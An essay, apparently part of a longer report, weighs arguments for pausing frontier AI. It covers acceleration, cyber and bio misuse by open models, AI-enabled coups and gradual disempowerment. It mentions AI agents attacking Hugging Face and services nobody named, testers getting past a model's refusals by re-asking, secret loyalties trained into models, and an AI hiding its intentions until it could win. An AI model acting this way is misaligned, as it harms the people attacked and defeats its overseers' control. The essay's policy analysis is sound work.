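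*'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also agreed publicly by that evening. In July, Hassabis had proposed a standards body that would test new models before their wide release. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days before Amodei's essay appeared. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

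Critics also doubt whether the companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race worsens the risks, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that when Anthropic races to stay in front and set an example, it makes others race harder. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

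A coordinated slowdown would help the leading company keep its lead, and could also suit a company that hoped to catch up, so rivals' agreement to one is weak evidence of what they fear. Anthropic's decision to let in outside evaluators is somewhat better evidence, because the evaluators could embarrass the company.

### Is AI progress accelerating?

AI now does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped optimise the computers it ran on, and one of its changes made them produce text over 20 per cent faster. But a company can automate most of its programming without making much faster progress if its researchers still spend most of their time deciding what to try or waiting for computing power.

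Some people inside the labs say the change goes beyond programming. Thezvi reports that Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder to find. Hammond fitted a straight line to the pace of model releases and projected a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. He left open whether daily releases would make sense, and the number of releases is a poor measure of progress because a company can release smaller improvements more often.

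Some people outside the labs see much less of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and wrote that Patel's account was "not what I am seeing at all". Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but agrees that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Faster AI research would show first inside a few labs, though, so an ordinary workplace is not the best place to look for it. The two sides may also mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". Amodei points out in his November essay that people use the term for everything from an AI that tidies up code to one that builds its successor without human help.

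Forecasters are also divided. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two researchers how likely AI was to surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Ege Erdil said about 20 per cent, and Daniel Kokotajlo said more than 50 per cent. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that the world needed a plan in either case.

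The argument about pace can hold even if AI progress does not accelerate. If capabilities advance steadily and safety research advances more slowly, the gap between them still widens. Without acceleration, though, there is less reason to single out automated AI research, and much less reason to think that only a year remains.

### "Pause to do what?"

Patel asked this question after Sanders cited him in calling for an immediate pause. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports his view that pausing then would make an AI takeover more likely. Patel would support a pause to ensure that the AIs about to start an intelligence explosion were well monitored, aligned and able to align their successors. But he warned that a global halt would be hard to sustain and that computing hardware would keep accumulating during it. If the halt collapsed, developers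 could presumably use all the extra hardware at once.

Patel and Amodei both think a slowdown is most useful once models are powerful enough to be worth studying, but they disagree about whether that time has come. Amodei thinks it has. He calls current models a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and believes even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Drake Thomas, one of his employees, listed more specific uses for the time: methods for seeing what happens inside a model, experienced independent auditors, thorough investigations of incidents, and better defences against biological weapons. Thomas put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at around 40 per cent.

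Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he spoke as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He wants labs to pause further progress in algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Better security would keep a later slowdown possible, but it would not solve alignment. He thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of working.

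Nate Soares doubts that security would help much, and called it futile once machines seriously begin to improve themselves. He would have preferred the July letter to mention an option to "stop" before automated research ran out of control. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, sees a broader purpose for a pause. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would give people time to work out how to build the technology safely, how to use it and how to regulate it.

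The answers also differ greatly in how much time they require. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement.

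Lifland's group also estimated how long Amodei's measures would delay AI progress. In November, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. If this wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, the group's model predicts that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up. The group estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days.

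These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, from people who expect extremely fast progress. They still suggest that Amodei's proposed measures would gain much less time than the year or two he hopes for, unless regulators lengthened the wait or added other limits.

Some of the work could also start without a slowdown. In August Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation wrote that, as far as he knew, only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on the alignment and control problems that matter most for self-improving AI. If he was right, OpenAI could have multiplied that effort several times by reassigning people. An extra year would do little good at a company that didn't move more researchers to these problems.

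### Is speed a motive of its own?

Speed is the main concern for some supporters of a pause. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post endorsing the July letter, focuses on the pace of change rather than on rogue agents or terrorists. It warns that enormous technological change in a very short time could strain social institutions that are already fragile, and it says people should have a chance to adapt. Amodei makes a related point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He suggests that political institutions, compared with AI, are about as slow as Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

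For most of the people who want to pace AI research, however, speed matters because it affects whether people can control AI. If AI reached superintelligence over forty years instead of four, but nobody had learned how to control it, Lifland would still object, since his stated goal is to prevent dangerous systems until people know how to build them safely. If progress stayed as fast as it is, but every system reliably accepted correction, Amodei's worry about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would disappear. So would most of his worry about AI that improves itself, because he fears that it will outrun people's ability to control it. He would still want more public deliberation, which he mentions only briefly.

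Hammond argues that an uncontrolled acceleration would make nearly everything worse, including concentration of power, social upheaval, rogue AI and the spread of weapons. That is plausible, but slowing down would not help equally with all of them. Extra time is useful almost by itself for problems of adjustment, because workers can retrain and companies can repair their software. It helps with loss of control only if researchers use it to solve the problem. It could even worsen concentration of power if the companies that set the pace used it to protect their position.

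These differences affect when a slowdown should end. Someone who objects to rapid change as such would want a permanent limit on the pace of development, no matter how safe AI became. Amodei wants to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", and would have no reason to continue the slowdown once prevention had caught up.

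## How far do misuse and concentration of power motivate a pause?

Fears of misuse and of concentrated power can both support a pause, but many people who hold them prefer narrower remedies, and some who worry about concentrated power think a pause would make that problem worse. Amodei wants to slow down until people can reliably control AI. That would not satisfy someone who mainly fears a terrorist with a brilliant AI assistant or a president with a robot army, because in both cases the AI does what someone asks.

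### Why an obedient AI would solve neither problem

If engineers learned to align an agent exactly with its user's goal, an extortionist's agent would break into the hospital the extortionist chose and leave everything else alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been of little use to an extortionist, because they went after services nobody had named and some of them refused to take part.

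The online forum post *Alignment to evil* argues that an organisation able to align a superintelligence could choose what to align it to, and would choose badly if it were not committed to the common good. While alignment remains unsolved, even a would-be dictator has some reason to hesitate, because the AI might turn on its owner too. Solving alignment would remove that reason.

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, whoever makes them. This helps against criminals, but it lets the developer decide what everyone else may do with the model. Publishing the model's weights gives that decision to every user, including criminals. A remedy for either misuse or concentrated power therefore tends to make the other worse. Anthony Aguirre calls this an "acute tension" in "Engineering the future," a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*.

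### What AI can already do for attackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking skill by the length of the tasks it can complete alone, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate the previous November was eight months. At the faster rate, that length would grow from one hour to almost six in a year, compared with less than three at the slower rate. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

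Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind closed ones. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

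The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress. It occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking again.

The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so these results don't show that anyone with a dollar can bring down a company. AISI also warned that open models might not match the April jumps as quickly, and its next test fits that warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a newer Chinese open model beat GLM-5.2 at attacking software but remained well behind the leading American models. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

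The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers testing through 2025, found that models beat its baseline for PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60 per cent. They also did better than such experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems that arise in the lab. This help would be useful to someone trying to make a pathogen, but they would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. The tests measured the models' knowledge and advice, so they don't show how much more likely an attack has become.

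### From misuse to a pause

Proponents of a pause start from how quickly dangerous abilities spread. If open models match today's most capable models within months, a company that restricts access to its own model only delays the danger.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, supported the bill but noted that an open-weight model can't have a kill switch.

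Defences take time. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Amodei fears a worse imbalance in biology, writing in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that capable models might quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

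Suppose a closed model becomes able in January to exploit a common weakness in hospital software, and hospitals need a year to replace the software. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open model can do the same between May and August, which leaves the hospitals exposed for five to eight months. If every developer had paused before January, the hospitals would have had time to replace the software.

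The pause would have to cover developers of open models too. If only the leading American companies stopped, those models would still catch up with them by August at the latest, and the hospitals would have no better AI than their attackers. Misuse is therefore a weak argument for a pause in one country.

### When narrower remedies would be enough

The hospitals' problem comes from the release of the weights, which a government could delay without stopping anyone from training models. Several other measures are also less restrictive than a pause.

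| Remedy | Enough when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls: the developer keeps the weights and vets the users of dangerous abilities | Every developer at that level does the same and nobody steals the weights | Someone publishes or steals an equally capable model |
| Safeguards: the model refuses harmful requests and the developer watches for misuse | Attackers have to use the developer's own service | Attackers have the weights |
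| Screening: companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences | Attackers have to buy from a company that checks | Attackers can manage with ordinary materials or an unscrupulous supplier |
| Mandatory testing before release, for open and closed models | Tests reveal the danger and every relevant country takes part | One country opts out, or users discover the ability after release |

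Amodei prefers mandatory testing. He concedes that it would have to be global to work, and thinks China might join because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too. The White House's voluntary framework falls far short of that. It reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on what developers may publish, similar to those on nuclear and explosives technology. He thinks misuse of today's most powerful tools is "probably" manageable with such restrictions and the will to enforce them.

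The blogger Scott Alexander, who says he worries about superintelligence, would not even restrict open models yet. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that campaigners should demand action in advance only when waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He thinks an AI takeover meets that standard because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it could win, whereas the first expensive hacking attacks would frighten governments into acting. He expects the same of bioterrorism, since most known attempts have killed nobody and AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective.

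Alexander recognises that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. There are two further problems. A pandemic virus, unlike anthrax, spreads from person to person, so the first successful attack could already be the catastrophe. And a government that banned open weights after a disaster could not withdraw the models already in circulation.

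A pause on training is most useful against misuse when developers cannot realistically keep the weights secret, or when no defence is likely to be ready in time. Biology may meet both conditions, but most hacking does not meet the second, because companies can repair software. Even for biology, governments could limit a pause to models with dangerous knowledge of viruses and still let developers improve AI that writes software or translates contracts.

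### How AI could make a coup easier

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explain how a handful of people, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. Their argument starts from the fact that anyone who wants to seize power now needs many other people to help, which protects democracies.

Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to close parliament. Officers stall, a clerk leaks the order to a newspaper, and the engineers who run the telephone network refuse to switch it off. The president has the title of commander but can't do the work alone. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle in stages:

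1. AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers. Governments adopt it for ordinary reasons, such as cost and speed.
2. The president arranges for the new systems to obey the president personally. The head of an AI company could do something similar in secret, by training a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys.
3. A small group gets sole use of the most capable systems. These may be far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion and designing weapons.
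4. The president gives the same order again, and the systems carry it out. The officers, the clerk and the engineers may object, but nobody needs them any more.

The AI in this example is perfectly aligned with the president. An AI that put the law above its commander would refuse the order, as the officers did. So whether alignment prevents a coup depends on whose instructions developers align the AI with, and the people who choose may be the ones planning the coup. A coup requires someone to plan it, unlike the gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over people's jobs.

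A secret loyalty could be as hard to detect in tests as a hidden goal that arose by accident, and AI systems that built their successors could pass the loyalty on to them. Better methods of looking inside a model would help with both problems, so a pause to develop those methods could serve people who fear coups or runaway AI.

Davidson and colleagues, however, mainly recommend measures other than a pause. They want rules that forbid AI systems to assist a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and arrangements that prevent one small group from having sole access to the strongest systems. Their argument is a forecast, and it is weakest today on physical force, because no army could yet replace most of its soldiers with machines. But once an army could, a president attempting a coup would face much less resistance, so these rules would have to be in place before then.

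### Unelected leaders and oligarchs

Campaigners usually talk about power in less dramatic terms. The 2023 pause letter objected to "unelected tech leaders" making decisions for civilisation, and Sanders objects to oligarchs controlling humanity's future. Both complaints are partly about who has the right to decide. Even a parliamentary vote to continue at full speed could satisfy someone who held only this objection.

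Others are more concerned about what AI companies could do with their money and influence. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became a leading donor to Donald Trump in January by giving $26 million to a group that supports him. Amodei warned about concentrated wealth the same month. His remedies, listed in Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026), include progressive taxes and large charitable donations. Tax and campaign-finance law can deal with ordinary political influence, but they would be of little use against someone who already had an obedient army.

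Aguirre treats concentration of power as a serious reason to stop. He writes that AI able to replace people wholesale would concentrate power in companies, governments or the machines themselves, and he calls not building it the "very first and most important step" against this. He turns to public ownership of AI, dividends for citizens and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first only after that. His argument applies even if the machines obey people. PauseAI goes almost as far in demanding democratic control.

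### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 a large group of companies used the same worry about power to argue against restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces their campaign to the release of Kimi K3, which came close enough to the best American models to alarm Silicon Valley. US officials reportedly might forbid American companies to use Chinese open models. On 24 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia shared an open letter in his first post on X. The letter, available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had been signed by more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August.

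The signatories argued that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They wrote that a few closed models would be single points of failure and could go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers', and they wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard would rule out most pauses, which aim to prevent harms nobody has yet demonstrated.

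Many signatories also stood to profit. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing power, and both can sell more when customers don't have to pay for the model. Mowshowitz thought this explained most of the letter. OpenAI and Google signed even though they keep their best models closed, which he took as a sign that signing committed companies to very little. Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of protecting its business. Self-interest on either side doesn't settle whether open weights spread power.

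Amodei replied that he had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that harmless ones were a public good. He said that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He agreed that open weights help competition, but said it was at least as likely that wide access to dangerous abilities would favour attackers.

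Alexander accepted more of the letter. He thinks open weights could determine whether people own their AI or use it on a company's terms, and he knew of no AI safety organisation that focused mainly on opposing open weights. Some had proposed policies that would rule out open-weight models, but regarded this as a side effect.

Mowshowitz was much less accommodating, writing that sufficiently capable open models are unsafe and "nothing can fix this". If they spread anyway, he expects governments to monitor everyone who might use them, so publishing the weights would eventually leave people less free. He answered the signatories' point about outside scrutiny by arguing that companies can let researchers examine a model's internals without putting the weights online.

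Aguirre had already questioned whether open models would do much to spread power. He notes that free operating systems have existed for decades, yet Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market. Unequal access to computing power is another reason for doubt. If a shopkeeper and a government download the same model, the shopkeeper can run one copy and the government a million. Open weights protect the shopkeeper against a supplier that raises its prices or withdraws its service, but they offer much less protection against a coup.

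### Would a pause itself concentrate power?

Critics often say that the leading AI companies want rules to keep smaller rivals out. Mowshowitz replies that the usual proposals would slow and burden those leading companies. He is right about a pause that applies only above a high threshold, since everyone below it could keep going and catch up. But a moratorium on new data centres, like the one in Sanders's March bill, would favour companies that already own many. The forum essay *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that a pause would also make a sudden leap in AI more likely, and so give one or a few AI systems immense power.

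Enforcing a pause could also concentrate power. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable harm*, another forum post, argues that whoever controlled the world's computing power in order to slow AI down might be able to create a permanent authoritarian society. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. Their proposed treaty would ban governments from building superintelligence too. They add that inspectors would hardly have to intrude on ordinary people, because frontier training now needs so many specialised chips.

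Controlling computing power may not be enough to sustain a long pause. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the computing power of a leader who has paused would catch up in just over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. To prevent this for decades, inspectors would have to police research as well as data centres, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require "extremely scary in itself". He thinks a large coalition could probably hold a pause for at least a few years by controlling computing power alone. The enforcer of a long ban would therefore be much more dangerous than the enforcer of a short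 pause.

Somebody must also decide when development can resume. Within one country, a regulator can do this without owning any AI, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. Carlsmith doubts that rival countries would trust an international body with their secrets. The countries might instead merge their projects or let the strongest country impose its terms, and either would concentrate power. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI agrees that a single central project would be a single point of failure, and says it does not propose one.

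Amodei's main fear about power is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. A pause that bound only democracies would make this more likely. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls a domestic ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament" and asks for a prohibition that also binds rivals. PauseAI wants a treaty that includes China, and argues in its *FAQ* that China's government has even more reason than others to fear a technology it can't control. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) considers such treaties unrealistic because states would have strong reasons to cheat and nobody could force a powerful one to comply.

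Whether a fear of concentrated power favours a pause depends partly on whose power a person fears. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country gets there first and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose an official values a world that her own country dominates at 100, a world that nobody dominates at 60, and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 to her on average and holding back is worth 54, so she holds back. Without the risk of extinction, rushing would be worth 100 and holding back 60, so she would rush. Her fear of foreign domination therefore does not by itself give her a reason to pause.

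One of her fellow citizens fears a coup at home and values a world dominated by their own rulers at only 20. Even with no risk of extinction, he prefers holding back, by 60 to 20, as long as the rival does too.

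## How far do job loss and fading human influence motivate a pause?

People could also lose income and influence to AI without anyone intending it. Companies might find AI cheaper than staff, and governments might come to depend less on citizens who no longer earn much. Many proposed remedies for job loss would let AI development continue. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence, is harder to remedy. It is also the best reason to doubt that the core risk is AI pursuing goals.

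### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). The labour market was a little weaker than that rate suggests. The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the rate fell because people left the labour force, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). But one bank economist told Carbonaro that ageing and immigration were holding back the supply of workers, and neither has much to do with AI.

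The signs of an effect on jobs are mostly in office work. In November the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that promotes retraining, published a report called *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives its main figures. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued its 2005–2019 trend, a shortfall of about 4.5 per cent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

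The report does not attribute the whole gap to AI. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain some of it. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued, which is doubtful when the labour force has shrunk by a million in a year. The report's more direct evidence is about entry-level jobs. In the year to June 2026, their share of job adverts was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the whole economy.

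Payroll records show a similar pattern. Researchers at Stanford University compared young workers in jobs where AI could do many of the tasks with young workers in other jobs. Employment in the first group was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the second, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Even so, the university's summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026), begins with the lack of widespread displacement.

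Studies of new graduates seem to disagree. In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker, Warren and a co-author found that employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, and earnings by 13 per cent. They scored each subject's exposure by the jobs its graduates usually took before the new AI models spread. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

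Both results can be right, because Fairlie and Wu looked at graduates in general, and the average could hide trouble in a few subjects. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café also counts as employed, and the Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors. But graduates have fared worse without AI. In 2017, young graduates were more likely than they are now to work in jobs that need no degree, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. The institute doubts that AI is behind the current weakness.

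AI has probably made it harder to start some office careers. That is a reason to worry about young workers, but on its own it would be a weak reason to stop training frontier models. People who want a pause because of jobs base their case mainly on what they expect stronger models to do.

### Slow AI down, or help the workers?

Senator Sanders, in his data-centre bill, and Robert O'Callahan, the Google programmer who signed the 2023 letter, both treated job losses as a reason to slow AI down.

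Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary and co-founder of RAISE US, shares much of their fear. She told Fortune (2026) that unemployment could rise high enough to destabilise American democracy. But in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026), she said of slowing AI down, "I don't even know what that means", and asked how anyone could do it globally. She also opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because she thinks a job gives people dignity and community as well as money.

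RAISE US has more than $500 million to test other ideas with state governors. One is to top up the pay of people who move to a lower-paid job, and another is a tax incentive for companies that retrain staff they would otherwise dismiss. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI are among the funders, and all three would rather pay for retraining than stop building AI. Raimondo expects the government to "shut down AI" if unemployment gets too bad, and tells companies that it is in their interest to prevent that.

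Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Irwin and Brown report that he puts full employment ahead of cash payments, because workers with several job offers can demand better pay. Dario Amodei favours progressive taxes, and Anthony Aguirre has suggested public ownership of AI and dividends for citizens.

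For someone who worries only about jobs, the weakness of a pause is that it postpones job losses without providing new jobs. Raimondo says that everything depends on how fast the economy can absorb the losses. This is an argument for pacing, although she doesn't draw that conclusion. If AI replaced a few occupations each year, slower progress and good retraining might be enough.

If AI could eventually do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, retraining would fail because few jobs would remain. People would then live on money from AI companies, distributed through taxes and dividends, and would depend on the government to keep paying them.

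### How people could lose influence without a takeover

That government might not stay willing, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The rest follows from the fact that none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
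3. As AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, AI will supply it more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and may even struggle to feed themselves.

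Wages make up about 60 per cent of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and because somebody pays you. If AI did all this work, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose to faster rivals. Workers would also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the change.

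Cultures have also depended on people, which has limited how harmful an idea can be and still spread. A cult that ruins its members, for example, eventually has none left. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas to one another could remove that limit. People might also give more of their attention to AI companions, which can be more patient than any friend.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need did much to bring about mass education and the vote, and that it restrains even dictators, because their police can refuse an order.

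The process could be pleasant for a long time. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. People might get richer while their share of economic decisions shrank. The calm employment figures of 2026 fit the argument, but they fit equally well with a future in which nothing of the kind happens, so the argument is hard to test early. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, puts the chance at 50 per cent that people will gradually hand over control in a way that ends in extinction, though this figure can only be a guess.

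Velland is an invented country. The table shows its government's yearly revenue, in billions of crowns, before and after firms that own AI take over most of the work.

| Source of revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 60 | 15 |
| Taxes on household spending | 25 | 15 |
| Taxes on AI-owning firms | 0 | 150 |
| Taxes on other firms | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

The government is twice as rich, and at first it pays generous benefits. But it now has less to gain from looking after people. Before the change, spending 2 billion crowns on schools raised pupils' later wages by 10 billion, and a 30 per cent tax on those wages brought back 3 billion. Now pupils have few jobs to go to, so the same spending raises wages by 1 billion and brings back 0.3 billion. If the government instead spends the 2 billion on power stations for data centres, AI firms' profits rise by 10 billion,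 and the same tax rate brings back 3 billion.

A general strike in Velland used to threaten nearly all of the government's revenue. It now threatens at most a quarter, because AI firms supply the rest, and they say they will move abroad if their taxes go up. People still vote, and a party that promises better schools may win, but its budget will depend on the firms. Nobody has seized power, and every AI system does what its owner asks.

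One proposed remedy is to tax the firms and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues don't reject such taxes, but they warn that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

### Lessons from oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument by comparing AI with oil. Countries that live off natural resources often neglect their people, since educating them adds little to the state's income. Economists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and somebody still has to pump it.

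Drago and Laine also suggest a way to tell whether the curse is taking hold, which is to check whether AI companies supply a share of government revenue like the share oil supplies in Norway or Saudi Arabia. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. In the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent in 2022. In Velland, AI companies already supply 75 per cent.

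The source of a government's money doesn't settle how it treats people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Norway became one of the richest and happiest countries in the world after finding oil, but it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service.

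Oman's rulers were generous partly because they feared a revolt, according to research that Drago and Laine cite. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would make rulers generous again, because a government with advanced AI could spot a revolt early and put it down with drones. Countries that already have strong institutions can still follow Norway's example. The comparison therefore supports the claim that Velland is in danger, but not the claim that its decline is inevitable.

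Drago and Laine also predicted in April 2025 that companies would stop hiring juniors well before they dismissed anyone, and that AI would then replace employees from the bottom up. The 2026 hiring figures fit the first part of that prediction, though high interest rates would produce similar figures.

They don't conclude that development should stop. They want technology that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, AI that answers to individual users, and stronger democratic institutions. They also want better defences against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of a catastrophe leads people to demand that only a few trusted groups control the technology.

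### Does it take AI that acts on its own?

Kulveit and colleagues write that people and institutions could cause all this by following their own incentives, without any "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent.

If engineers made every AI system accept correction and shutdown, Ana Ruiz, the invented member of parliament, would withdraw her bill, because her case for a pause depended on loss of control. Velland would be no better off, because its AI systems were obedient all along. This is the strongest argument against treating goal-pursuit as the core risk. A terrorist or a would-be dictator can also do great harm with obedient AI, but other people can try to stop that person, whereas in Velland there is nobody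 in particular to stop.

The claim that the process needs no unusual autonomy is less convincing. Drago and Laine explain that office analysts kept their jobs when laptops arrived because nobody could give a laptop a task in plain English and expect it to do the job. AI can replace the analyst only if it does the task with little help. If a person had to direct and check every step, the company would still need plenty of staff. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to let AI choose investments and suppliers, because waiting for human approval would be too slow. So the economic part of their argument depends on capable agents, though the agents don't have to be disobedient.

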